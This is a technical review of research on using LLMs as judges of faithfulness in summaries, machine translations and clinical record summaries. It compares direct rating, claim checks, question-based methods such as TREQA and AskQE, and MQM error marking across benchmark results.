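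Two datasets contain long documents, one with 17 scientific papers and the other with 17 government reports. The paper gives their average length as about 27,000 words, but the unit is probably characters, because it also lists the one-sentence BBC summaries at 105 words. The documents would then average about 4,500 words. For consistency, *τ* was 0.46 on the scientific papers but only 0.12 on the government reports. For coverage, which uses questions derived from the source, it reached 0.52 on the government reports.

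The number of questions may explain the difference. The model writes four to ten questions about a summary, regardless of its length. The summaries of the reports were almost three times as long as those of the papers, so most statements in the report summaries would go unchecked. Coverage suffers less because the coverage questions are about the document's main points, which is close to what the human raters were judging. Tying the number of questions to the length of the summary could fix this, but it would take more computation.

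Direct rating has its own problem with long texts. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) notes that most metrics built for short texts assume that a model can process the whole source and summary at once. A check that works through questions or claims does not need the whole source at once, because it can look up a few relevant passages for each question or claim.

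### Scoring one point at a time

In direct rating, a model can also rate the parts of a summary separately. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, used Llama 3.1 8B to summarise chat conversations as a series of points and to judge the summaries. When the model rated all the points together on a five-point scale, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.16. When it rated each point separately and a program averaged the ratings, the correlation was 0.47. The correlation rose to 0.58 when the model gave a yes-or-no verdict on each point and the program adjusted each verdict by the model's confidence, measured from the token probabilities.

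Splitting the summary therefore accounts for most of the gain from 0.16 to 0.58, and the form of the score accounts for the rest. But the human raters had also scored each point separately, and the researchers had averaged those scores, just as the better method does. Malin and colleagues note that this shared structure may have raised the better method's correlation. When they reduced the human scores to yes or no before averaging, the three correlations fell to 0.02, 0.26 and 0.38. The order stayed the same, but even the best judge's scores then correlated only weakly with the human scores.

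Training a model to combine LLM ratings with word overlap and other measures raised the correlation for summaries from 0.578 to 0.581, which is no real improvement. The other measures apparently added little to the LLM ratings.

A claim check with small models gave a similar result. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, had a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to run on a home computer, split each output into claims. A much smaller entailment model then compared every claim with the whole source, its halves, its quarters and so on down to sixteenths, up to 31 passages in all:

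claim score = highest probability that a passage supports the claim − highest probability that a passage contradicts it

For "She takes 50 mg of lisinopril daily", the passage with the correct dose might give a 0.95 probability of contradiction, while the highest probability of support from any passage might be 0.10. The claim then scores 0.10 − 0.95 = −0.85, and one claim at or below zero is enough to flag the whole output. The method was tested on four benchmarks, three of summaries and one of biomedical answers. On three of the four, it did better than asking the same compressed models to reason about the whole output. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test a question-based check and make no claim about larger judges.

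### True statements that the source does not contain

A model's own knowledge can mislead it when it judges a summary. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article about a murder suspect in Belfast. If a summary adds "a city in America", the detail is both false and unfaithful to the article. If it adds "a city of the United Kingdom" and the article doesn't mention the country, the detail is still unfaithful, but a model may accept it because it is true.

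They made such additions automatically, by attaching a correct or incorrect description to a name in a sound summary. Their 1,336 summaries are split roughly evenly among those with a true addition, a false addition and no addition, and the judge had to classify each one. This is harder than judging faithfulness alone, because the judge must also decide whether an addition is true.

GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference. It did slightly better, at 0.50, with a claim check that looked up the most relevant passage of the article for each claim, then searched for outside information if something was missing. The same procedure improved the smaller Llama 3 8B's score much more, from 0.33 to 0.46.

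Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors after step-by-step reasoning. In 19 of them, the model had called an unfaithful summary faithful because it relied on information from its training or treated the added information as part of the article. Looking up evidence corrected 11 of the 19. Using a larger model was not a reliable fix, since the scores of Qwen2.5 models rose with size but levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. The claim check works better because the judge compares each claim with a particular passage, and it is easier to notice that a country is missing from one passage than from a whole article. However, as the check caught more true additions, it made more mistakes on the other two kinds of summary.

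The study did not include a question-based check, which might or might not have exposed the addition. Asked "Which country is Belfast in?", a model that relies only on the article should find no answer and so expose it, but a model that answers "the United Kingdom" from memory would produce a match and hide it. Nguyen and colleagues' prompt instructs the model to use only the document, but GPT-4o's errors suggest that models don't always follow such an instruction. The same could happen with "cough probably due to lisinopril".

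### Summaries that careful readers interpret differently

Some summaries have no single correct verdict. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, cite a summary in which Angela Merkel says that Europe can no longer depend on others "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article supports the summary if this phrase means that she spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, but not if it means that Trump commented on both subjects. Trained linguists and two experts found ambiguities that could change the verdict in 131 of 770 sentences (17%) from meeting summaries.

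The researchers proposed a debate between four copies of Llama 3 70B. They told two copies that the summary was faithful and two that it was not, regardless of what the model would have concluded on its own. The copies argued for up to three rounds, and if they still disagreed, further copies read the arguments and voted. The table shows balanced accuracy on four collections of summaries.

| Method | Meetings | Interviews | CNN and Daily Mail | BBC |
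|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 68.2% | 56.2% | 60.2% | 68.1% |
| Majority of repeated verdicts | 69.1% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| Debate without assigned positions | 69.1% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 70.2% |
| Debate with assigned positions | 75.1% | 66.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% |
| Three such debates, all copies vote | 78.1% | 69.3% | 69.1% | 73.6% |

Debate hardly helped unless the models were assigned positions, because a model that has to argue that a summary is unfaithful often finds a real error it would otherwise overlook. It also reports more errors that aren't there, so the false-alarm rate rose. The method needs a lot of computation, since one debate can take 12 replies and three debates 36, not counting the final vote.

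The arguments from the debate also helped identify ambiguous sentences. Koupaee and colleagues first asked a single judge for 41 verdicts on each sentence and treated a nearly even split as a sign of ambiguity. The balanced accuracy was 52.0%, hardly better than chance. This method can miss ambiguity because a model may choose the same reading every time, even when another is possible. Giving a model the debate arguments and a list of types of ambiguity raised balanced accuracy to 71.4%.

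Removing the ambiguous sentences improved every judge's agreement with the human labels, so some of the errors benchmarks count against judges are reasonable readings. This also affects comparisons between studies, since some results, such as FaithJudge's best, leave out the unclear cases. A question-based check has no obvious advantage in scoring, because it would count a second reading as a mismatch. But a person who saw the question "What did Trump comment on?" with two different answers could tell which phrase was in dispute.

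### Whether newer judges have changed the order

No study published in 2026 appears to have tested questions and ratings on the same summaries with the same current model. The methods' ranking also varies across older tests. QAFactEval slightly outperformed the best entailment model in Fabbri and colleagues' 2021 tests, but did worse than both entailment models on MSumBench.

The closest tests with newer models judged answers to questions, not summaries, and checked claims instead of asking questions. On ASQA, Zhang found that splitting the reference into claims was more accurate than splitting the answer, and this also held with Claude Opus 4.6. A stronger model therefore did not remove the need to start from the reference when looking for missing content. A single judgement with a detailed rubric was more accurate than splitting the answer but 12.5 to 21.3 points less accurate than splitting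 the reference. On answers that might repeat common misconceptions, splitting the answer was significantly better than the single judgement for two judges.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether scores fall steadily as an answer gets worse. In one series, the date of the American Declaration of Independence changes from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776 and then to 1781, and by the last version the colonies are declaring independence from Spain. A method that splits texts into claims tracked the decline in quality better than LLM judges that rated the whole answer. However, the experiments date from 2025, and the judges were given a correct answer for comparison.

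Both direct rating and claim checks now seem adequate for ranking summarization systems. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), ratings by five LLMs broadly confirmed the human evaluation, which found human-written summaries more informative and more faithful than LLM-written ones. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) used claim checks in both directions to compare 28 models, and three different judges produced similar rankings. In the same study, however, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy at verifying single facts was only 77.4%. Single verdicts also depend on which model is the judge. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that some models consistently report too many errors in short hotel descriptions, and others too few.

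Zhang and colleagues found that human labels can be lenient, so better judges may not produce higher correlations with them. All five of their LLM judges found fault with between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, depending on the collection. MSumBench showed signs of the same leniency within single sentences. Using a larger judge also does not settle which people it should agree with. When Narayanan made the judge 64 times larger, it still agreed with the experts far more than with the crowdworkers.

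For summaries, the case for breaking the task into parts is therefore stronger than that for using questions. Small models gain most from breaking the task up, and finding omissions requires starting from the source. The main sign that asking questions itself helps is still Cattan and colleagues' test with one small model. A developer who only wants to rank summarisers can use direct rating, which costs least, but none of these methods is accurate enough to replace a person's check of an individual summary.

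## Translations: the two methods compared

Translations are simpler to judge than summaries in one respect, because nobody has to decide first which facts the output may leave out. Translation also has its own judging method, error marking, in which the judge lists the faulty passages and a program computes a score from the list. The most direct test of question-based checks on translations compares these checks with error marking.

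### Scoring a list of errors

The standard scheme for human annotators is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional marks the faulty words (the error span) and gives them a category, such as mistranslation or omission, and a severity. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses the standard weights, which deduct 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error.

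Suppose a system translates the lisinopril source into French like this:

> Elle prend 50 mg de lisinopril par jour depuis mars. Elle tousse depuis deux semaine. Pas de fièvre

An annotator might mark four errors.

| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50 mg" instead of "5 mg" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| No sentence about penicillin | Omission | Major | 5 |
| "semaine" instead of "semaines" | Grammar | Minor | 1 |
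| No final full stop | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The translation loses 11.1 points. Only the dose and allergy errors concern faithfulness. Because every error has a category, a developer could count just those two and get a loss of 10 points, which isn't possible with a single score from 0 to 100. But the weights are crude, because five missing plural endings lose as many points as a tenfold dose error.

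Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a simpler scheme. Annotators mark error spans and their severity, but not their categories, and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves, guided by the errors they marked. The WMT25 contest used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two.

GEMBA-MQM uses an LLM as the annotator. Its prompt, as described in *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), combines short MQM-style instructions, the same for every language, with a few worked examples. The method needs only one request, like direct rating, but also gives a reason for a low score, as a question-based check does. The results depend on the model and the prompt's wording. When *TQLite* (2026) ran the GEMBA-MQM prompt with newer models on translations from 2022, the open model Gemma 3 27B matched or beat GPT-4o on every measure, while Qwen 3 models did poorly. A slightly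 different prompt lowered accuracy a little.

### Scores and error spans at WMT25

The LLM judges that led the system rankings at WMT25 did worse than word-overlap measures on single passages, partly because they had no reference translation. For single passages, the organisers measured how often a method ordered translations of the same source as people did, with an allowance for ties. An entry based on OpenAI's o3 scored 0.549 with the reference and 0.499 without it, while chrF scored 0.554.

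Lavie and colleagues also tested a control model that was given the translation but not the source. Its agreement with human scores on single passages was 0.494, slightly higher than the 0.489 for GPT-4.1, which was given both. A model without the source cannot check whether a dose was translated correctly, so agreement with these human scores is weak evidence that a judge can recognise an unfaithful passage.

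A separate part of the contest tested error marking by comparing the characters a judge marked with those people had marked. Suppose an annotator marks "50 mg" (5 characters) in the French translation and a judge marks "50 mg de lisinopril" (19 characters). The judge has found the error, but its recall is 1 and its precision is 5/19, so its F1 is only 0.42. Marking the right words with the wrong severity earns half credit.

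Almaghout and colleagues report that the best entries, all based on LLMs, reached a character F1 of 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for human annotators. Differences in where a span begins and ends cannot explain this gap, because human annotators face the same problem. Lavie and colleagues also report large differences between languages.

### Which errors the judges miss

Almaghout and colleagues examined the gap more closely with four LLMs. Part of their data came from the 2023 contest, where professionals had annotated English–German and Chinese–English translations three times with MQM. The table shows F1 for pairs of annotators. Two annotations counted as a match if they overlapped by at least one character and had the same category or severity.

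| Kind of error | Two people | Gemini 2.5 Flash and a person | Three other LLMs and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Any major error | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Any minor error | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.16 |

The LLMs were nearly as good as people at finding mistranslations, and most were close on major errors. They were much worse on minor errors, and three of the four missed most of the omissions that people had marked. For the French translation above, an LLM judge would be more likely to catch the wrong dose than the missing allergy. The human figures are low too, so even professionals often disagree about what counts as an error. The models may have seen these 2023 annotations in training, which would make them look better than they are.

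On the WMT25 data, the LLMs were further behind. The character F1 between two people was 0.43, while between an LLM and a person it was 0.16 to 0.18. The LLMs also gave the position of each marked passage as a pair of numbers, but for at least 80% of passages these pointed to the wrong words, so the researchers had to find the passages by searching for the quoted text. An application that relied on the numbers would usually highlight the wrong part of a translation.

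Gemini's scores, at least, were less of a problem than its spans. They agreed with people's scores significantly better than people agreed with one another in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and significantly worse in 20. The worst disagreement was over translations into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of these were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and people scored them zero, as instructed. The LLMs had the same instructions but gave high scores because the translations were accurate. The LLMs failed to follow instructions, but this doesn't show that they misjudged faithfulness.

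### A better prompt and more thorough annotators

Popov and colleagues found that LLMs could mark errors as well as experts can. They collected 600 English–Russian translations from the 2024 and 2025 contests and had three professional linguists mark the errors in each one. Two linguists' marks served as the standard, and the third's showed how well a person could do. The table compares each method's marks with the experts' and shows how often the method gave the better of two translations the better score.

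| Annotator | Recall | Precision | F1 | Better translation picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5% | 75.3% |
| WMT's own annotators | 12.3% | 61.9% | 20.6% | 42.7% |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | 43.0% | 31.3% | 58.7% |
| New prompt with GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | 46.2% | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| New prompt, three models combined | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1% | 69.3% |

With the same model, the new prompt found about twice as many errors as GEMBA-MQM and was slightly more precise. The new prompt contains a short description of the task and two worked examples, chosen to cover most kinds and severities of error. Several experts had agreed on the annotations in these examples. Their agreement seems to have mattered, because in an earlier test with GPT-5.2, examples with WMT's own annotations gave an F1 of 37.0%, lower than the 39.3% without any examples.

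When GPT-5.4 looked for errors of meaning and errors of language separately, the merged list had an F1 of 45.5%, lower than the 48.7% for a single request. Combining the lists of three different models worked best, but combining three runs of one model also reached 50.8%. Even the best combination was worse than the third expert at picking the better translation, so a method that finds as many errors as an expert may not be as good at choosing between translations.

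WMT's own annotators had marked only about an eighth of the errors that the experts found in these Russian translations. If annotators for other languages missed a similar share, judges at WMT25 would have lost points for marking real errors that the annotators overlooked. Popov and colleagues' English–Italian results at WMT25 are consistent with this explanation. Their three-model combination found 70.1% of the errors that people had marked, but only 10.5% of its own marks matched a human one. Some of the unmatched marks must be false alarms, but nobody has checked how many.

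The span scores from the two studies and the contest are not comparable, because Popov and colleagues give full credit for a mark that overlaps an error by even a single character. They also chose their prompt using the same Russian translations they use for their main results. On other languages, which are a fairer test, the combination had a higher F1 than a second human annotator for English–German (39.7% against 35.7%) and Chinese–English (49.9% against 42.9%), but a lower one for English–Italian (18.2% against 22.6%).

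Popov and colleagues estimate that judging 10,000 translations would cost about $48,900 with one expert, $1,720 with the three models and $85 with GPT-5.4 alone.

### The WMT26 results

LLM judges did much better on single passages in the next contest, WMT26. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, gives the organisers' figures for eight language directions and a result for TransRubric, Tencent's own judge.

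| Method | Single passages | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| TransRubric, using Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET22, a trained metric | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| gemba-poly, using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.510 | 0.884 |

The strongest LLM judges were now well ahead of chrF and COMET22 on single passages, even though those two metrics had a reference translation and the LLMs did not. Newer models are probably part of the reason, since the judge based on the older Llama 3.3 still did worse than chrF. But the improvement since 2025 is hard to measure, because both the measure and the human scores changed. The figure for single passages now depends on the size of the differences between scores, whereas WMT25 counted only their order. The human scores in WMT (2026) came from contrastive ESA, a new version of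 ESA in which annotators rate several translations of a passage at once.

The first two rows of the table show two ways of using Gemini. TransRubric has it identify each error, with its type and severity, before it gives a score. The results differ from those of the contest's own Gemini entry by less than 0.01 in both columns. For a strong model, listing the errors apparently does little to improve the accuracy of the score, though the list is still useful to anyone who has to correct the translation.

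For their WMT26 entry, described in *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tried six prompting strategies and also chose one that doesn't ask for a list of errors. It asks GPT-5.4 only for a score, without reasons. Low cost was one of their criteria, so their choice shows only that the other prompts were not clearly better.

Human ratings are a less stable standard than such small differences might suggest. In *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. Repeated runs of one judge should agree more than ten different people do, so the smaller spread doesn't prove that TransRubric is accurate. In choosing between two translations, the annotators' scores matched a standard set by translation experts 54.7% of the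 time on average, and TransRubric matched it 59.9% of the time.

### Reading tests and MTEQA

Researchers were using questions to test translations before LLMs existed. Since the early 1990s, they have asked people comprehension questions about machine translations. A translation is good enough if its readers answer as well as readers of the original. *ASKQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) reviews this work. In a 2011 study of English–Czech translation, the share of yes/no questions that readers answered correctly differed between translation systems. In a 2012 study of Polish–English translation, readers gave fewer correct answers when a translation contained more errors.

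Question-based tests measure whether a translation serves its purpose, but someone has to write the questions and mark the answers. Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) say in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* that this work is the main reason most researchers abandoned the tests in favor of ratings. They also point out that the people writing the questions had not seen the translations, so they had to ask about every important detail to be sure of catching an error.

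MTEQA, published in 2021, automated question-based checks of translations. It picks phrases from a human reference translation, generates a question for each, and compares the answers from the reference with those from the machine translation. Its scores agreed well with human judgement when used to rank whole translation systems. But it needs a reference, which is rarely available in ordinary use, and it checks only the phrases it picks.

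### How TREQA works

Fernandes and colleagues use LLMs to remove both limits. Their method, TREQA, compares alternative English translations of the same paragraph:

1. An LLM reads the source, a reference translation or both, and writes English questions with short answers. The prompt asks for key phrases, concepts or names that could reveal a mistranslation.
2. The program discards the answers but keeps the questions.
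3. An LLM answers each question again from the source or the reference. These answers become the standard.
4. The same LLM answers each question from every translation.
5. LERC, the trained scorer of answer pairs, compares each answer with the standard, and the program averages the results for each translation.

The version that matters for faithfulness uses no reference translation, so the model has to read a foreign-language source and answer in English, which is harder than answering from an English text. Fernandes and colleagues also tried replacing LERC with an LLM in the last step, but the LLM gave many answers the same score of 4.

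The model that writes the questions can be given only the source text, or the translations as well. Suppose two systems translate a French version of the lisinopril source into English, and only one gives the dose as "50 mg". A model given only the French might write a question about when the cough began, which both translations have right. If it is also given the translations, it can detect that they disagree about the dose and write a question about that.

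But when the model sees the translations, its questions can inherit their errors, and it may take its answers from a translation instead of the source. Fernandes and colleagues tried skipping the third step and using the original answers as the standard. Accuracy then rose sharply if the better translation came first and fell below chance if the worse one did, because the model had often copied answers from the first translation. Answering the questions again from the source or reference reduced this bias.

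### Questions against error marking

The TREQA paper provides the best available comparison because Fernandes and colleagues also ran GEMBA-MQM with the same three models. They used two collections of literary translations for which experts had chosen the better of two versions. One contains 180 pairs of machine-translated paragraphs from six languages. The other, Par3, pairs Google Translate's version of a passage from a German, French or Russian novel with a human translation. The table shows how often each method, working without a reference translation, preferred the same version as the experts. The Par3 figures are averages over the three languages.

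| Texts and model | Error marking | Questions, translations hidden | Questions, translations shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary paragraphs, GPT-4o | 40.6% | 43.9% | 56.7% |
| Literary paragraphs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 56.1% | 55.0% |
| Literary paragraphs, Qwen2.5 72B | 55.0% | 57.8% | 46.7% |
| Par3, GPT-4o | 43.1% | 46.0% | 48.7% |
| Par3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.1% | 46.7% | 52.4% |
| Par3, Qwen2.5 72B | 51.5% | 48.4% | 50.3% |

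On the literary paragraphs, each model did best with questions. But with 180 pairs, a result near 50% has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, so guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%. Seven of the nine results fall in that range. The highest, 57.8%, is barely above it, which would not be unusual for the best of nine results from guessing. The five highest results are within three points of one another, too close to rank. xCOMET, a trained metric, scored 55.6%, which is close to those five.

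With GPT-4o, questions written with the translations in view matched the experts' preferences on 29 more pairs than error marking did, a difference too large to dismiss. GPT-4o's error marking did worse than guessing would, possibly because it often found the same number of errors in both translations, and a tie cannot match a preference. If so, the questions helped mainly by breaking ties.

On Par3, the order changed, and error marking with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best method in all three languages, at 62.0% for German, 54.0% for French and 61.3% for Russian. The best question-based results from any model were 52.0%, 47.3% and 58.7%. With GPT-4o, however, questions were still better than error marking in every language. Which method was better therefore depended on the model and the texts.

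Question-based checks may be at a disadvantage on Par3 because of its human translations. A literary translator can reword a sentence freely, so an answer taken from a good translation may still differ from the standard. The experts also judged overall literary quality, including style, and a question about a fact in the story is unlikely to reveal that one version is better written. Neither collection measures faithfulness alone.

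On the literary paragraphs, showing the translations to the model that writes the questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 12.8 points but lowered Qwen's by 11.1. Fernandes and colleagues checked how often the answers contained the words that experts had marked as errors. When Qwen saw the translations, the answers resembled the errors more but contained them in full less often, which may explain the drop. On Par3, showing the translations helped all three models in every language.

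Question-based checks were more accurate with a reference translation. On the literary paragraphs, all six combinations of model and question type scored between 58.3% and 65.0% with a reference, compared with 62.2% for the trained metric COMET and 43.3% for MTEQA. Fernandes and colleagues did not run GEMBA-MQM with a reference, so these figures do not show which method would gain more from one.

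### Different questions on every run

TREQA's results also vary between runs, because an LLM can ask many different questions about a paragraph. Fernandes and colleagues ran it five times with each of three Qwen models, with some randomness in the model's word choice. One run reached nearly 70% on the literary paragraphs, well above the average. Even without randomness, small differences in how the hardware did the calculations could change the questions. Showing the largest Qwen model the translations made its results more stable, probably because the differences between translations limit which questions are worth asking, but showing them to the smallest model made it less accurate.

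A developer could average several runs, but this would cost more. Choosing the best run would not work, because the developer can't identify it without the experts' verdicts.

The researchers also read through cases where the version with Qwen2.5 72B disagreed with the experts, and found three kinds of failure:

- The questions missed the errors, repeated them, or asked about something that both translations had wrong.
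- The model gave a wrong answer, for instance by inferring something that the text did not contain.
- The experts' preference was unclear, so no method could be expected to match it.

Better models should give fewer wrong answers. All three models in this comparison date from 2024, and the comparison has apparently not been repeated with current ones. Popov and colleagues have since shown how much a better prompt can improve error marking, but TREQA has not been tested against that stronger version.

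### A check for people who cannot read the translation

TREQA helps a developer choose between translations. Ki and colleagues address a different problem: someone who reads only English has a French translation of a health notice and must decide whether to send it out. Error marking would highlight French words, which such a person cannot judge. Their method, AskQE, shows English answers instead:

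1. GPT-4o splits the English source into single facts. A smaller model removes any that the source does not support, which leaves about three per passage.
2. Llama 3 70B reads the source and the facts, and writes questions, 3.4 per passage on average.
3. Google Translate turns the French translation back into English, a step called back-translation.
4. Llama answers each question from the source and again from the back-translation.
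5. A program measures how similar the two answers are, for example with word F1, and averages the results.

For the French translation with the wrong dose, the back-translation would read "She takes 50 mg of lisinopril". The user would see "5 mg" beside "50 mg" and know to ask a translator about the dose. A question about allergies would also reveal the missing sentence.

Back-translation can make mistakes too. Ki and colleagues think a good system may add errors, which would make the check too cautious, but is unlikely to hide errors already in the translation. That seems reasonable for a wrong number, which a translation system will normally copy, but less certain for garbled wording, which a system trained to write fluent English may repair. AskQE was indeed poor at detecting spelling mistakes in the translation. Still, in the researchers' tests, answering from the back-translation separated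 minor errors from critical ones better than answering directly from the translation.

Ki and colleagues first tested AskQE on texts about COVID-19 in five languages, into which GPT-4o had inserted eight kinds of error. The average score, measured by word F1, was lower for serious errors, at 0.50 for changes of meaning compared with 0.82 for spelling mistakes. But AskQE had difficulty with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". Ki and colleagues class these as minor, but in medicine they are not always minor. A patient whose pain is "very severe" may need faster treatment than one whose pain is "severe", yet a question such as "What symptom does the patient have?" would get the answer "pain" from both texts.

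Real errors were much harder to separate. BioMQM is a collection of biomedical translations in which professionals have marked the errors. The table gives AskQE's average score for passages grouped by their most serious error.

| Most serious error | Average score (word F1) |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.736 |
| Minor | 0.720 |
| Major | 0.700 |
| Critical | 0.688 |

The scores are in the right order, but they span less than 0.05. Even passages with nothing worse than a neutral error score about a quarter below the maximum, probably because back-translation changes the wording, which word F1 penalises. That noise can easily hide a difference of 0.05 when a passage has only three or four questions.

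AskQE correlated best with the professionals' judgements when it compared answers by their embeddings (Kendall's *τ* = 0.265). This correlation was higher than those of two trained metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, and of BT-Score, which compares the source with the back-translation.

### Accepting or rejecting a translation

Ki and colleagues then simulated the user's decision to accept or reject a translation. They counted rejection as correct if the translation contained a major or critical error, and used a program to sort each method's scores into "accept" and "reject".

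| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| AskQE, answers compared by word F1 | 75.75% |
| AskQE, answers compared by embeddings | 63.77% |
| BT-Score | 68.85% |
| xCOMET, overall score | 63.77% |
| MetricX | 59.57% |
| AskQE, reject if more than 1 answer differs | 42.16% |
| AskQE, reject if more than 3 answers differ | 68.37% |
| AskQE, reject if more than 5 answers differ | 74.19% |

AskQE's best version is right 75.75% of the time, which may be only one or two percentage points better than accepting every translation. The comparison leaves out that policy, but the last row gives a good idea of how it would do. The rule in that row rejects a translation only if more than five answers differ, which requires at least six questions, and the average passage has 3.4. The rule can therefore reject very few translations, yet it is right 74.19% of the time, so accepting all of them would probably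 be right about as often.

The trained metrics did worse than that, but they may still have caught more of the dangerous translations. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate would be more informative than overall accuracy, which cannot show whether they did.

The version of AskQE with the best correlation was 12 points less accurate at these decisions than the version that used word F1, so a developer who chose between them by correlation alone would have picked the worse one for this purpose.

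Ki and colleagues did not test AskQE with real users, so we don't yet know whether people make better decisions when they see the questions and answers. A person might do better than the program, because people are less easily misled by differences in wording. The researchers also did not compare AskQE with an LLM that reads the English and the French and rates the translation directly. Such a judge could explain in English any error it found, without back-translation, and would need only one request.

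## Clinical notes: rating against a physicians' rubric

Hospitals use LLMs to write mainly visit notes, which AI scribes draft for clinicians to correct and sign, and summaries of patients' records, which let doctors prepare for appointments without reading the full record. Researchers who test LLM judges on these documents mostly use direct rating with a detailed rubric.

### The work a judge would replace

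A model judge would replace the experts who rate notes when a hospital or developer tests AI scribes, not the clinician who signs the note. This rating takes a lot of work. In a test led by the Veterans Health Administration, which NEJM Clinician describes, 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes on each of five simulated visits. Six raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, scored all of them, for a total of about 420 ratings. The AI notes scored lower than the human ones, according to HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026).

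A judge could also flag drafts that need a closer look before clinicians sign them, since clinicians may otherwise review them only briefly. In *Impact of an AI medical scribe after 375 000 notes*, a study co-written by employees of the scribe's maker, clinicians at a Swedish healthcare provider spent a median of 93 seconds editing a note.

### A nine-part rubric for record summaries

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested whether an LLM could rate summaries of medical records as physicians do. Their rubric, the PDSQI-9, adapts an older form for rating clinical notes, the PDQI-9. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how a panel of experts revised the older form over several rounds, paying particular attention to known LLM weaknesses such as hallucinations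 and omissions.

The rubric has eight items scored from 1 to 5 (cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct and synthesized) and a yes-or-no item for stigmatizing language. Hallucinations should lower the score for "accurate", and omissions the score for "thorough". Suki, which sells an AI scribe, criticises the older form for measuring overall quality instead of errors typical of LLMs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*.

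GPT-4o and two smaller open models wrote 200 summaries from the records of University of Wisconsin patients, each covering three to five visits. Seven physicians rated the summaries, though not every physician rated every summary. Croxford and colleagues used 160 summaries to develop the judges and 40 to test them. Each judge received the same material as the physicians: the patient's notes, the summary, the rubric and the specialty of the doctor the summary was for. The researchers ran each judge seven times and compared its median scores with the physicians' median scores.

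The best judge was o3-mini with five worked examples in its prompt. Its intraclass correlation (ICC) with the physicians was 0.818, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.772 to 0.854. One evaluation took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents, compared with about 10 minutes and $50 for a physician.

The table shows the ICC for six of the judges. Training means adjusting the model itself on the physicians' ratings. In the second stage of training, the model learned to prefer the physicians' median scores to the same scores raised by one point, which was meant to make it less lenient.

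| Judge | No examples | Worked examples | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.803 | 0.818 (five) | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.762 | – | – |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.733 | 0.698 (one) | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.698 (five) | – |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.721 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.004 (one) | 0.560 |

Worked examples raised o3-mini's agreement by only 0.015, well within the margin of error. They slightly lowered agreement for GPT-4o and Mixtral, and a single example sharply reduced Llama's. Fine-tuning helped Llama a great deal, but Llama still did much worse than larger models without fine-tuning.

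Croxford and colleagues also had several models discuss each summary before settling on scores. The best group, made up entirely of o3-mini, reached 0.768, lower than o3-mini alone, and cost three times as much. In one case, the physicians' median score for organization was 3. A single o3-mini also gave 3 because it detected a statement that was out of chronological order. In the group, the model assigned to score harshly and the one assigned to score generously both gave 5, so the group's score was 5.

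The researchers also tested whether the method would transfer to 31 summaries of patients' current diagnoses, drawn from another hospital database and rated with a different rubric. The ICC for o3-mini was 0.710, even though this task might seem easier because the judge also received the correct list of diagnoses. Some of the agreement on the first task may therefore depend on the rubric or records used there.

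### What the agreement figure leaves out

An ICC of 0.818 sounds like close agreement on every score, but three features of the calculation make it look better than that.

First, Croxford and colleagues used a form of the ICC that measures consistency rather than absolute agreement. It ignores a constant offset, so the judge in the earlier example, who scored every text two points too high, would get a perfect 1 instead of 0.56. This matters because o3-mini's scores typically matched the physicians' or were one point higher, so with a fixed pass mark, some summaries would pass on o3-mini's scores but fail on the physicians'.

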